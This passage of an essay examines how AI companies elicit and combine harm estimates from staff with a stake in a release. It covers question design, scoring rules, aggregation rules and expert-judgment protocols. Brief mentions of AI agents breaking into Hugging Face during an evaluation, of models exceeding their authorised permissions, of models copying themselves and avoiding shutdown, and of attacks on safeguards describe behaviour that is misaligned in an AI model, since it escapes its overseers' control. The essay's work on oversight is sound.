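Evaluators could start by publishing their successive drafts. METR, for instance, showed Anthropic a list of disagreements and a full draft before it finished its review. If METR published each version, readers could see which criticisms became milder. Some would have changed because Anthropic corrected a mistake, so METR would need to explain each change, but readers could then judge whether the reasons were good.

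## Eliciting estimates from people with a stake

Outside reviewers mostly work with harm estimates that a company has already collected from its own staff. The company can limit the influence of a stake earlier, during elicitation, the process of asking people for estimates. It chooses what to ask, what respondents know when they answer, who sees the answers and whether to pay for accuracy. Rewriting a question costs almost nothing, but a payment large enough to outweigh a stake in a release can run to millions of dollars.

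### Asking for a number

METR recommended that future versions of the survey about Claude Opus 4.6 add an answer choice for a chance below 1%, or let respondents enter any percentage. The second option is better, because "below 1%" includes figures on both sides of the 0.5% break-even point in the earlier examples.

Numbers are also harder to reinterpret later. Piercey (2009), in *Motivated reasoning and verbal vs. numerical probability assessment*, studied accounting, where people often want to reach a particular conclusion. He predicted that they would justify an optimistic phrase by reserving the option to redefine it if things went badly. An engineer who called an accident "unlikely" can say afterwards that she meant 30%, but not if she wrote 1%. A company that has to publish words can put the numerical range in brackets beside each one. Readers then come much closer to the intended meaning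 than when the ranges are in a separate table.

A good question also specifies an event, a date and a condition. Two people may give different answers to "Is this model dangerous?" only because they define "dangerous" differently. That is less likely if the company asks, "If we release this model to all customers on 1 December, what is the chance that it will cause more than $100 million of damage by 30 June?"

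The company should also ask how likely harm is if it holds the model back, because staff will still use it internally. If someone answers 3% for a release and 2% for internal use, the release adds one percentage point. Without the second question, a supporter of the release might truthfully report the one-point increase and an opponent the 3%.

METR also asked for neutral wording, a larger sample, and a description of what access respondents had to the model and for how long. Neutrally worded questions would cover what the model can and cannot do, without hinting at what the company expects. METR suggested tracking measures such as research spending and algorithmic efficiency, which depend less on what staff believe.

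Following up only with people who gave high answers can bias the count, but a company can avoid this by following up with a random sample. In the earlier example, five of 16 people gave high answers, and a fifth of all answers would change on a second asking. If the company follows up with eight people chosen at random, on average 0.5 high answers will become low and 1.1 low answers will become high. Doubling both changes to represent all 16 people gives a final count of about six, the same as a full follow-up. One small sample could easily be off by one or two, so questioning everyone is better if there is time. Sending everyone the same written questions would also reduce the pressure that METR feared people might feel in a conversation.

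### What respondents know when they answer

In the lawsuit and paid-adviser experiments, people were less biased when they judged the evidence before learning of their stake. Employees already know that they own shares, but they don't have to know which answer would help a launch. The company could collect estimates before it sets a release date. It could also give staff unlabelled test results from several models, including old ones, so that they can't tell which results come from the new model. People who have used the new model for weeks would probably recognise it, so this works better with staff from other teams, who know less about the model.

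Respondents should also write down their estimates before they hear anyone else's, because the first number people hear tends to pull their own towards it. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer found that experts who listed arguments against such a number were less affected by it. The number and the arguments had additive effects, which suggests that listing arguments offsets the pull without removing it, so it is safer to keep the number from people where possible. Staff who already know the grade in the company's last risk report can list reasons why it might no longer apply.

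Before the company sees the staff's estimates, it should decide how high an estimate would stop a release. Suppose it sets a limit of 0.5% and the staff's combined estimate is 0.8%. Executives can still release the model, but they have to explain why they changed the limit. Without a limit set in advance, they could decide that 0.8% had always been acceptable, and might sincerely believe it.

However, a limit that everyone knows also gives people with a stake a target. If the limit is 0.5%, an engineer who believes the risk is 0.8% knows that an answer of 0.4% would favour release. Boutilier (2011) points out in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* that a decision-maker can reduce, but not eliminate, this temptation by hiding how forecasts lead to decisions. Suppose the engineer's answer will settle the matter, and she thinks the limit is equally likely to be anywhere between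 0 and 1%. Lowering her answer from 0.8% to 0.4% then raises the chance of release from 20% to 60%, whereas it would raise it from 0 to 100% if she knew the limit was 0.5%. A company could commit to a limit without giving estimators a target by lodging it with its board or an auditor before testing and revealing it once the estimates are in.

The company should also collect estimates separately from recommendations. Someone who has decided to recommend a release and has to enter a probability of harm on the same form may pick one that supports the recommendation. The company could ask one group for the probability of harm, another for its size and a third for the benefit of release, without showing any group the others' figures. A person who wants the release could still skew her own figure, but she would not know how much she had to change it to justify the release.

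### Reasons, audiences and anonymity

Asking people to consider that they might be wrong corrects more bias than asking them to be fair. Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), in *Considering the opposite*, compared the two approaches in two experiments, with 150 people in all, on how people take in new evidence about social issues and how they test their impressions of someone's personality. In both experiments, prompting subjects to consider the opposite possibility, through direct instructions or through materials that made it more noticeable, corrected more bias than telling them to be as fair and unbiased as possible.

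These experiments concerned existing beliefs and impressions, not a stake in the answer. The closest evidence from people with a stake is the small experiment in which Babcock and colleagues had litigants list the weaknesses in their own case. Zhou's *Mitigating the Influence of Motivated Reasoning on Auditor Judgment* (2018), which he was still revising in December 2025, describes the evidence on reducing such bias among auditors as limited.

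The exercise takes little effort, so it is worth trying anyway. Before settling on a figure, each respondent could write down how the model might cause an accident within a year and why a year might pass without one. Everyone should do both, because if only people with low estimates had to consider the opposite, the exercise would tend to raise the average whether or not it had been too low.

Having to explain an estimate to someone can improve it or make it worse. *Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviewed research on when accountability reduces bias, leaves it unchanged or increases it. The psychologist Philip Tetlock later told Government Executive (2017) that most forms of accountability do not improve judgment. To be useful, accountability must start before people make up their minds. They must expect questions from an audience that they respect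 and whose views they don't know, and they must not feel pressure to justify what they have already said or done.

It matters that the audience's views are unknown, because people who know them can save themselves trouble by agreeing. People who don't know them have to prepare for objections from any direction. *Do the Right Thing* describes a simulated meeting about an advertisement, attended by staff from several advertising agencies. Accountability sometimes led them to emphasise information that was acceptable to the people they answered to rather than the most accurate information.

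An engineer who has to defend her harm estimate to the executive in charge of the launch is in much the same position. She would come closer to Tetlock's conditions if she knew from the start that she would explain her reasoning to an outside reviewer, whom the company would pick at random after she submitted her estimate. If she learned about the reviewer only after submitting it, she might just look for ways to defend it.

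Anonymity would also protect her from the executive. METR's concern about pressure in conversations suggests that anonymous estimates might be higher, but METR did not measure this. Nobody appears to have compared signed and anonymous harm estimates inside an AI company. A company could do so in its next survey by choosing at random who signs. Even if anonymity removed the fear of reprisal, a shareholder would still gain from a release.

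Anonymity also prevents anyone from holding respondents accountable or asking them what they meant. An outside organisation could solve this by collecting signed answers, questioning the respondents and passing on only their figures and reasons. In a survey of 16 people, though, colleagues might still guess who wrote a technical explanation.

### Why ordinary payments for accuracy fail

A company could instead pay staff for accurate forecasts. A proper scoring rule sets the payment so that a person with no other stake expects to earn the most by reporting her true belief. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) explains that there is roughly one such rule for every strictly convex function (a curve that bends upwards throughout). All of these rules reward honesty, but some reward gathering information more strongly than others.

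The quadratic rule, also called the Brier rule, is among the simplest. Let *r* be the reported probability of an accident, and let *x* be 1 if the accident happens and 0 if it does not. *K* is the scale of the payment in dollars:

payment = *K* × (1 − (*x* − *r*)²)

If the person's true belief is *q*, the penalty she expects, as a share of *K*, is

*q*(1 − *r*)² + (1 − *q*)*r*² = (*q* − *r*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

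Her report affects only the first term on the right, which is zero when she tells the truth. Reporting *r* instead of *q* therefore leaves her worse off by *K* × (*q* − *r*)² on average.

Suppose the company will release a model only if her estimate is 1% or lower. She believes the risk is 3%, and a release would be worth $100,000 to her. Reporting 1% costs her 0.02², or 0.0004, of the payment scale. If the scale is $1 million, she gives up $400 to gain $100,000. At that scale, anyone with the same stake who believed the risk was between 1% and about 33% would profit from reporting 1%. The scale would have to exceed $250 million to stop her from doing so.

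The logarithmic rule pays *K* × ln(*r*) if the accident happens and *K* × ln(1 − *r*) if it does not, usually on top of a fixed fee, because both amounts are negative. The expected cost of shading is

*K* × [*q* ln(*q*/*r*) + (1 − *q*) ln((1 − *q*)/(1 − *r*))]

which comes to about 0.0132 of the scale in this case. The cost is higher because the rule depends on the ratio between probabilities, and 3% is three times 1%. A scale of about $7.6 million is enough to match her stake.

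The table shows what she would gain or lose under each rule by reporting 1% instead of 3%, at the scale that just matches her stake. It leaves out the $100,000 from the release itself.

| Rule | Scale | Extra payment if no accident happens | Lost payment if an accident happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic | $250 million | $200,000 | $9.8 million |
| Logarithmic | $7.6 million | $155,000 | $8.3 million |

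The logarithmic rule has a much smaller scale, but its penalty for shading an estimate is nearly as large. Few employees could pay $8.3 million, so the company would have to set aside a huge bonus for each of them and take most of it back after an accident. A serious enough accident could also bankrupt the company or leave nobody able to settle the payments.

No formula that rewards only accuracy can do much better. The employee thinks there is a 3% chance of an accident, so a penalty that applies only after an accident must be at least $3.3 million to cost her $100,000 on average. The company can use a smaller penalty only if it sometimes pays people more for a high estimate even when nothing went wrong, as Boutilier's remedy does.

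### Offsetting the stake

Boutilier imagines a mayor who has to decide whether to hold a ceremony in the park or in a banquet hall. She asks the local weather forecaster, who is related to the hall's owner and gains if she rents it, so he has a reason to exaggerate the chance of rain. Boutilier's solution is to subtract the forecaster's gain from his fee:

payment = ordinary score − expert's benefit from the decision taken

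The expert also receives the benefit itself, which cancels the deduction and leaves only the ordinary score. Boutilier proves that, in his model, every payment that makes honesty the expert's best choice is an ordinary score minus the benefit.

For the employee who believes 3%, the company would subtract $100,000 if it released the model. She would then gain nothing from the release and would still lose $400 by shading her estimate, at a scale of $1 million. But she might refuse to take part, since she would be better off keeping quiet and hoping for a release. The company could order her to give an estimate, or it could pay her $100,000 if it held the model back and nothing if it released it. This payment would make her indifferent to the decision, and adding a small ordinary score would give her a reason to be accurate. With 16 such employees, each delay would cost $1.6 million, which a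 large AI company could easily afford.

The harder problem is that Boutilier's rule requires the organiser to know what each decision is worth to each person under every possible outcome. An employee's shares might rise after a release but fall sharply after an accident. The company would then have to make up her loss, and so would be compensating staff for an accident that their own estimates had helped to cause. Other benefits, such as a promotion or the pride of seeing one's work in use, have no market price.

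Mistakes about the stake weaken the remedy. Boutilier shows that if the organiser knows the value of each decision to the expert only to within a range of width *δ*, and uses the midpoint of each range, the expert can gain at most *δ* by misreporting. Even a small error matters when the harm is rare. If the company underestimates the employee's stake by $10,000, it needs a quadratic scale of $25 million to stop her from reporting a 3% risk as 1%. If it subtracts $100,000 when her real stake is $60,000, she does better when the release is stopped, so she has a reason to exaggerate the risk.

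Boutilier notes that small misreports change a decision only near the limit, where the decision-maker is nearly indifferent between the options. If an employee reports 1% when she believes 1.1%, the company releases a model that it was almost willing to release anyway. The scoring rule therefore needs to punish misreports severely only around the limit.

He also advises decision-makers to consult experts who have small stakes or who share the decision-makers' interests. For AI companies, experts with small stakes are the safer choice. An engineer who wants exactly what the chief executive wants has no reason to mislead him, but her honesty won't protect outsiders if she and the chief executive both undervalue harm to them.

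Boutilier's rule deals with shading, so it does not correct the estimate of someone who has already persuaded herself that the risk is 1%. The rule might also reduce motivated weighting if the company announced it before she saw the evidence, because she would have less money at stake. But she would still want to think well of her own work, and nobody has tested the rule on harm estimates.

### Forecasts that nobody can test

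The mayor can find out whether the forecast was right wherever she holds her ceremony, because her choice does not affect the weather. An AI company cannot always check an estimate of harm, because if a high estimate stops a release, nobody finds out whether the release would have caused an accident. The company can therefore score only the estimates for systems it releases.

This can tempt even an expert with no interest in the decision. Suppose a company will adopt whichever of two security designs has the lower reported chance of a breach. The expert believes the chance is 40% for design A and 90% for design B. If she says so, the company adopts A, and her expected penalty under the quadratic rule is 0.24 of the scale. If she claims that A has a 95% chance of a breach, the company adopts B, whose result is easier to predict, and her expected penalty falls to 0.09. Her claim about A is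 never tested, because the company doesn't adopt it. At a scale of $10,000, the lie reduces her expected penalty by $1,500.

Othman and Sandholm first formalised this problem in 2010. It arises in decision markets, where people forecast the result of each possible action and the organiser uses their forecasts to choose one. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) notes that if the organiser always takes the action that looks best, no scoring rule can guarantee that forecasters do best by being honest.

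Chen and co-authors showed that the organiser can restore the expert's incentive to be honest by choosing partly at random. *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis* (2012) sets out the version that Chen and Kash published in 2011. The expert reports the chance of each outcome under every action, and a rule fixed in advance turns her report into a probability of taking each action. The organiser can then divide her score by the probability of the action taken. If design B has a 1% chance of being chosen, its score counts 100 times when it is chosen. On average, the expert earns as much as if the organiser had tried both designs, so lying about either one costs her money.

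Applied to releases, this method would require a company to sometimes release models it believed were dangerous. If a model had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe and the company used a lottery that released it 1% of the time, the lottery would add a 0.1% chance of catastrophe just to keep the company's forecasters honest. The people who might die would not have agreed to this. Staff would also probably expect the board to cancel any dangerous release the lottery chose, which would leave high estimates untested, as before.

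Making the chance of release tiny would not solve the problem. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) warns that small probabilities make payments highly variable and expose the organiser to large losses. Dividing a $1,000 score by a one-in-a-million chance of release would give a payment of $1 billion.

A staged release can provide part of the missing evidence at much lower risk. Before giving a model to 50 customers, a company could ask staff to estimate the chance that the model will exceed its authorised permissions at least once in the first month. The company would learn the outcome before the wider release. Payments also work better for more common events. Reporting 10% instead of an honest 30% costs 0.04 of the quadratic scale, a hundred times as much as reporting 1% instead of 3%, so a scale of $2.5 million would match a stake of $100,000.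 The stake in a small trial is probably lower too.

Random choice is acceptable when every option is safe enough. The company could draw lots to decide which customers get the model first, or which of two adequate monitoring systems protects each customer. It would learn whether staff can predict the differences between the options. It would learn less about rare accidents, which may never occur among 50 customers, and nothing about models too dangerous for even a small trial.

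The company could also ask for forecasts of a proxy, a related result that it will observe whatever it decides. *Proxy Forecasting* proposes this as an alternative to random decisions. For a new model, the proxy could be whether an outside team finds a way past the model's safeguards in two weeks of testing. Testing has its own risks (OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation), but the company would run most such tests anyway.

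Somebody still has to connect the proxy to the harm. Suppose an employee puts the chance that the team will succeed at 20%, and the risk of a serious accident at 4% if it does and 0.25% if it doesn't. Her overall estimate is

0.2 × 4% + 0.8 × 0.25% = 1.0%

A scoring rule can reward her for honestly reporting 20%. But if she lowers the 4% to 2%, her overall estimate falls to 0.6%, and the outside team's result cannot show that she was wrong.

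### Scoring answers against other answers

In 2004 Drazen Prelec proposed a payment that needs no outcome at all, the Bayesian truth serum. Each respondent answers a question and also predicts what percentage of the others will give each answer. An answer scores well if it turns out to be more common than the respondents predicted:

score = ln(actual share of the answer / average predicted share)

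Suppose 30% of staff say that a model's risk is high and the other 70% say it is low, but the average prediction was that 20% would say "high" and 80% would say "low". An answer of "high" then scores ln(0.3/0.2), or 0.41, and an answer of "low" scores ln(0.7/0.8), or −0.13. The averages are geometric means, and a separate score rewards accurate predictions.

The method works because people treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think. A worried employee expects more of her colleagues to be worried than an unworried employee does. She therefore expects worry to be more common than the group predicts, and can earn the most by saying she is worried.

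This reasoning holds only if she believes the others are answering honestly and predicting well. Prelec's proof also assumes many respondents who start with the same beliefs. Sixteen employees are not many, and engineers and safety researchers probably start with different beliefs. The payment must also outweigh whatever respondents would gain from a release.

Even if all these conditions held, a bias shared by everyone could survive. Suppose half the staff would believe the risk is high if they owned no shares, but owning shares has reduced this to 10%. If staff predict, on average, that 8% will answer "high", that answer scores 0.22 and "low" scores about −0.02. Each person still does best by reporting what she believes, and the survey accurately records that 90% of staff believe the risk is low. The formula compares answers only with other answers, so it cannot detect that owning shares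 changed what staff believe.

Asking staff to predict their colleagues' answers may be useful even without a payment. If 10% of staff call the risk high but staff predict, on average, that 30% of their colleagues will, they may have misjudged their colleagues, or some people may be hiding their views. The company could repeat the question anonymously to find out which is more likely.

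## Combining estimates that depend on role

After collecting harm estimates, a company has to combine them. Suppose nine employees who worked on a release each put the chance of a serious accident at 0.3%, and three outsiders each put it at 3%. The company will release the model if the combined estimate is below 0.7%. The decision then depends on the aggregation rule, which turns the twelve estimates into one.

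| Aggregation rule | Combined estimate | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.3% | Release |
| Average log-odds, equal weight for each person | 0.54% | Release |
| Average log-odds, equal weight for each role | 0.95% | Hold back |
| Average percentage, equal weight for each person | 0.98% | Hold back |

All four rules have respectable defenders, so an executive who had already seen the estimates could get the decision she wanted by choosing a rule. The company should therefore choose both the rule and the release limit before anyone sees the estimates. It should also decide in advance whom to ask. If it had asked five staff members instead of nine, the average log-odds per person would have given 0.72%, and the company would have held the model back.

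### Medians and trimmed averages

A median needs no data beyond the answers, and one careless or dishonest person can rarely move it far. But if the three outsiders in the example raised their estimates to 90%, the median would still be 0.3%.

A trimmed average leaves out the same number of answers at each end and averages the rest. Leaving out one at each end gives 0.48% on the log-odds scale. Leaving out three at each end removes every outsider and gives 0.3%.

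Both methods treat distance from the majority as a sign of error. That makes sense when people make mistakes independently, but a shared stake can shift most of the estimates in the same direction. Medians are therefore safer for combining estimates from people in the same role than from people in different roles.

### Equal weight for each role

A company can instead average the log-odds within each role and then average the results. With *R* roles whose averages are *L*₁ to *L*_R, the combined log-odds are

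*L* = (*L*₁ + … + *L*_R) / *R*

In the example, the average is (−5.81 − 3.48) / 2 = −4.64, or 0.95%. The company only needs to know each person's role, and it can no longer reduce the weight of the outsiders' estimates by surveying more staff.

It can still change the result by redefining the roles. If it counted engineers and product managers as separate roles, the outsiders' weight would fall from a half to a third, the estimate would fall to 0.65%, and the release would go ahead. The result also depends heavily on a few people. If one of the three outsiders had said 0.3%, the estimate would also have been 0.65%.

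Using equal weights also means trusting the outsiders' view as much as the staff's, which may not be warranted when the outsiders are three people who spent two days reading documents.

### Weights from questions with known answers

Roger Cooke's classical model weights experts by their performance on test questions from their field, whose true answers the organiser knows or will learn. Experts answer these alongside the real question. For each quantity, they give three values that they think the truth has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance, respectively, of falling below.

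These values divide the possible answers into four bands. Over 20 questions, a well-calibrated expert should find about one true answer in the lowest band, nine in each of the middle bands and one in the highest. Let *s*ₖ be the share of true answers that fell in band *k*, and *p*ₖ the expected share. The mismatch is

*D* = Σ *s*ₖ ln(*s*ₖ / *p*ₖ)

The calibration score is the probability that a well-calibrated expert would show a mismatch at least this large by chance. For *N* questions, the organiser calculates it by comparing 2*ND* with a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. *Structured Expert Judgment for Asian Carp with Out-of-Sample Validation*, which used this method, describes the score as a p-value.

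| Expert | True answers in each band, lowest to highest | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal result | 1, 9, 9, 1 | 1 |
| First engineer | 1, 10, 8, 1 | 0.97 |
| Second engineer | 0, 4, 11, 5 | 0.003 |

If the questions were about numbers of security incidents, the second engineer would have underestimated them too often.

Each expert also gets an information score, which is higher for those who concentrate their probability in narrow ranges. The organiser multiplies the two scores to get each expert's weight, and may give no weight to anyone whose calibration score falls below a cut-off. Narrow ranges cannot make up for poor calibration. Even if the second engineer's information score were twice the first's, she would get only about 0.6% of their combined weight.

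The organiser then averages the experts' whole probability distributions. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) warn against averaging the stated percentiles instead. If one expert's range is 0.1% to 0.5% and another's is 1% to 9%, averaging the ends gives 0.55% to 4.75%, which leaves out all of the first range and much of the second. In their data, performance weights improved predictions by 43% and equally weighted distributions by 29%. Performance weights beat equal weights in 26 of 33 studies when researchers set the weights using some test questions and checked them on others.

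The method is hard to apply to AI catastrophes. As *Expert Elicitation* notes, people turn to expert judgment when other data do not exist, and without such data the judgment is hard to check. A company could ask experts to predict security incidents or successful attacks on its safeguards, but skill at predicting these may not carry over to rarer and larger harms.

An engineer with a stake in a release may be accurate about another company's old model but too optimistic about the one she is about to launch. If the test questions covered only models like the first, her weight would reflect her skill but not her bias. The questions would have to come from earlier launches in which she had a similar stake, with her answers recorded beforehand. Collecting 20 such questions could take years, and Hanea and Nane, in *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model*, already call the method fairly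 demanding.

### Subtracting the effect of a role

A company might try to estimate how far each role shifts its members' answers and subtract the shift. Let *x*ᵢ be the log-odds that person *i* reports:

*x*ᵢ = *θ* + *β*_role + *e*ᵢ

Here *θ* is the estimate everyone would share without role effects or noise, *β*_role is the shift due to a person's role, and *e*ᵢ is individual noise. To estimate the gap between roles, the company needs several people in each role, preferably answering several questions.

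The gap between the roles is not enough to determine *θ*. In the example, the two roles are 2.33 apart in log-odds. *θ* corresponds to 3% if the outsiders have no role shift, 0.3% if the staff have none, and 0.95% if the two shifts are equal and opposite. The last figure is also the result of giving each role equal weight. All three assumptions fit the twelve answers perfectly, so more answers of the same kind would not help the company choose among them.

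The role term also includes the effect of what people in that role know. Suppose staff have correctly learned that a repair works, and this knowledge accounts for three-quarters of the gap, while their stake accounts for the rest. Someone with the staff's knowledge and no stake would estimate 0.54%, and the release should go ahead. Correcting the staff's answers for the whole gap would instead give 3%. If knowledge accounted for only a quarter of the gap, the right estimate would be 1.7%, and the company should hold the model back. The release decision therefore depends on separating the effects of knowledge, selection and stake, the problem discussed earlier.

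Outcomes of earlier trials can help correct an estimate. Suppose staff had put the chance of a security breach at 5% in each of 40 small trials, and breaches occurred in four, or 10%. Applying the same correction to their 0.3% estimate would raise it to about 0.63%. But with only four breaches, the true breach rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 24%, which would put the corrected estimate between about 0.2% and 1.7%. The company would also have to assume that staff misjudge catastrophes in the same way as ordinary breaches.

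Random assignment can isolate the effect of one part of the stake. If reviewers who know that a launch depends on their answer report odds 20% lower than reviewers who do not, the company can raise the first group's odds by a quarter. It would not correct the rest of the gap, which may reflect differences in knowledge. This correction would still miss the effect of owning shares if both groups own them.

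### Delphi and IDEA

Group protocols are meant to improve the estimates before anyone combines them. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) lists the core principles of the Delphi method as repeated rounds, anonymous feedback and controlled interaction. Participants give estimates, see what the group said and revise their answers. Anonymity makes it harder to defer to a senior colleague, but people can still defer to a majority.

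Suppose the organiser tells all twelve people in the example that the median is 0.3%. If the outsiders move a third of the way towards it on the log-odds scale, their estimates fall to 1.4%. The average with equal weight for each role then falls to 0.65%, and the release goes ahead even though nobody has offered a new fact. The organiser can reduce the pressure to move towards the median by showing each role's answers separately, with people's reasons, and can keep the first answers for comparison.

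A large Delphi study of AI risks in late 2025 involved 272 experts from 37 countries, drawn from industry, academia, government and civil society (MIT Sloan, 2026). They rated 24 risks over three anonymous rounds, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports that the estimated likelihood of catastrophic harm was above 5% for every risk. For five groups of risks, including weapons and cyberattacks, it stayed above 10% even with practical safety measures.

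The core researchers declare no competing interests but say that some panellists may work for organisations with commercial or policy interests in AI. Readers cannot tell from this which answers to adjust, or in which direction. Results by type of employer would be more useful, especially since many risk frameworks treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as "intolerable", according to IDM. A modest shift in one large group's estimates could move a risk across that threshold.

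The IDEA protocol, named for its steps "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate", is a modified version of the Delphi method. Experts make their own estimates, discuss them and then revise them privately, and the organiser combines the revised figures. For each quantity, they give a lowest and a highest plausible value, a best guess and how confident they are that the true value lies in that range. The discussion is meant to clear up ambiguous wording and share evidence, not to produce agreement. If the outsiders learn about the successful repair, they have good reason to lower their estimates. But if staff are the only people who can explain the evidence, the discussion can also spread their bias.

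### Adversarial collaboration

In an adversarial collaboration, opponents work together to design a test that could settle their dispute, as Mellers, Yuan and colleagues explain in *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, ran one on AI risk in April and May 2023 and published the results in 2024.

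For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited 11 people who were sceptical of AI risk and 11 who were concerned about it. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments, and the other two were experts in the field. All the concerned participants were experts. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. The participants read, debated and looked for "cruxes", questions whose answers would change their minds.

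The groups estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse by 2100.

| Group | Median at the start | Median at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% |

Even this small convergence was partly due to outside events. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three attributed this to policymakers and the public paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

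Each group could summarise the other's arguments, so misunderstanding does not explain the remaining gap well. Different forecasts for the next few years do not explain it well either. One of the questions whose answers would narrow the gap most was whether METR or a similar organisation would find by 2030 that AI had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown, but learning the answer would on average close only about 5% of the gap. The groups were much closer on a wider set of severe harms over the next thousand years, to which the sceptics gave 30% and the concerned 40%. Much of their disagreement was therefore about how soon harm would come and what form it would take.

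Rosenberg and colleagues mention motivated cognition as a possible reason the debate changed so little, but the study could not test it. The researchers chose the groups for their opposing views, and staff at the project's funder, Open Philanthropy, helped find the concerned participants. The groups therefore differed in stake, training and prior belief all at once.

The collaboration also did not settle which aggregation rule to use. With equal weights, averaging the log-odds of the two final medians gives 1.7%, while averaging the percentages gives 10%.

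The institute's later work suggests that track records would not settle the dispute either. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* checked 2022 forecasts from a larger group of 169 people on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Superforecasters and experts did about equally well overall. Both groups underestimated AI progress, so giving either group more weight would not remove that error.

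Since June 2025 the institute has also regularly surveyed experts, superforecasters and the public. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that about half of the variation in experts' forecasts came from disagreement between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. A company that records only one figure per person would miss that uncertainty.

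In the panel's first three surveys, forecasts from computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists differed significantly in only 32 of 408 comparisons (7.8%, compared with about 5% expected by chance). This is weak evidence about what people with a stake in a release would say, because the questions mostly concerned AI progress, not harm from a respondent's own product, and only 20 of the 76 industry respondents worked for one of five leading AI companies.

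The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives estimates of the chance that, by the end of 2050, AI will cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. In the survey of May and June 2026, the median estimate was 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the public. Superforecasters gave a higher estimate than experts for this lesser harm, so someone who is sceptical about extinction need not give low estimates of every harm from AI.

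The panel also estimated the chance that, by 2100, an AI catastrophe kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. The median expert estimate was 2% if AI progress is slow up to 2030 and 10% if it is rapid. Asking for estimates under each condition shows whether people disagree about the danger or about the pace of progress, which an average of unconditional answers would hide.

### Expert judgment in AI risk models

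Researchers have begun to use expert estimates in quantitative models of AI risk. These models break a harm into steps, such as the number of attackers, their chance of success and the damage from each attack. The non-profit SaferAI tested part of the approach in a two-hour workshop, which Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) describe in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*.

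The organisers invited 20 cybersecurity experts, seven of whom answered every question. The experts estimated the chance that a criminal group would succeed in creating malware with help from an AI model, given the hardest test task the model could solve. The organisers supplied a figure of 25% for a group without such help. The experts estimated 30–35% with the models then available and 40–65% with a model that could solve the hardest tasks.

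The organisers put colleagues from the same organisation in different groups and included people from both the public and private sectors in each group. This exposed people to views from outside their workplace, but the final averages did not correct for anyone's employer. The organisers also excluded two experts' answers after discussions confirmed that the experts had misread the question. That may well have been right, but a company should set the grounds for exclusion in advance and check every answer against them, for the same reason that it should not follow up only high answers.

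Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) set out SaferAI's fuller method in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, published in December. They acknowledge that expert opinions can reflect personal biases, which they try to limit by using the IDEA protocol and combining several experts' estimates. Their simulation repeatedly picks one expert at random, with equal probability, and uses that person's estimates for the whole model. This preserves the links between an expert's answers, but nine experts from one company would still together have three times the influence of three outsiders.

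To test whether a reviewer would notice bad estimates, they also falsified three of 12 probabilities, along with the reasons for them, and sent all 12 to a cybersecurity expert. He objected to all three false ones. A company could adapt this test to check whether reviewers' stakes bias them, by making some false estimates too high and others too low. If reviewers with shares in the company caught the high ones more often than the low ones, and other reviewers did not, the shares would be a plausible cause. The original test had only one reviewer, so it is weak evidence of how well others would do.

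Human experts are scarce, and one risk model can take them up to a month of part-time work. SaferAI therefore also used a language model to play five cybersecurity experts. People with a stake may have chosen the model's instructions, as with Anthropic's use of Claude to look for failures. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) add in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that the estimates are circular, because they come from the same kind of system as the one being assessed. Five answers from one language model also provide much less independent evidence than answers from five people.

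Jackson and colleagues drew on a workshop where 22 experts discussed interests more directly. Some participants wanted developers to build the basic risk models and external evaluators to challenge them with independent information. Participants also objected to an organisation selling services to a developer and later auditing it. These proposals deal with interests by dividing up the work, but they leave open how much weight a developer's estimate should get if the evaluator still disagrees.

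### Reporting the spread by role

A company can report the disagreement as well as the combined estimate. In the example, it would report that nine staff gave a median estimate of 0.3% and three outsiders gave a median of 3%. It would also report the range in each group and the number of people who declined to answer.

It could also report how much weight the outsiders would need for the decision to change. If *L*_S, *L*_O and *L*_T are the log-odds for the staff, the outsiders and the release limit, that weight is

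*w* = (*L*_T − *L*_S) / (*L*_O − *L*_S) = (−4.95 + 5.81) / (−3.48 + 5.81) ≈ 0.37

Readers who would give the outsiders more than 37% of the weight should oppose the release, and those who would give them less should accept it. They can then debate how much each group knows. If the threshold had been 95%, the disagreement would hardly have affected the decision.

Jackson and colleagues point out that disagreement between risk models helps identify the assumptions that matter most. Two models may also disagree about the size of a risk but agree on which safeguard would reduce it most. A company could then adopt that safeguard without first settling how large the risk is.

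Publishing the spread does not remove the need for a decision rule, because an executive who receives two medians and no rule can act on the one she prefers.

### Acting on an upper estimate

When a harm is severe, a company might act on a high estimate instead of a central one. Part of the case for this comes from how expected harm is calculated. If an executive thinks the staff's estimate of 0.3% and the outsiders' estimate of 3% are equally likely to be right, she needs their average, 1.65%, to calculate expected harm. Averaging the log-odds instead gives 0.95%, which would understate the expected harm. When she averages the percentages, giving the outsiders' estimate only about 15% of the weight is enough to stop the release.

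Jackson and colleagues add that risk models cover only some of the ways harm could happen, so their results may in effect be lower bounds. If the scenarios in a model accounted for half of the real risk, an estimate of 0.5% would mean a risk of 1%. They suggest that enforcing a risk threshold may require upper estimates, while choosing between safeguards may not.

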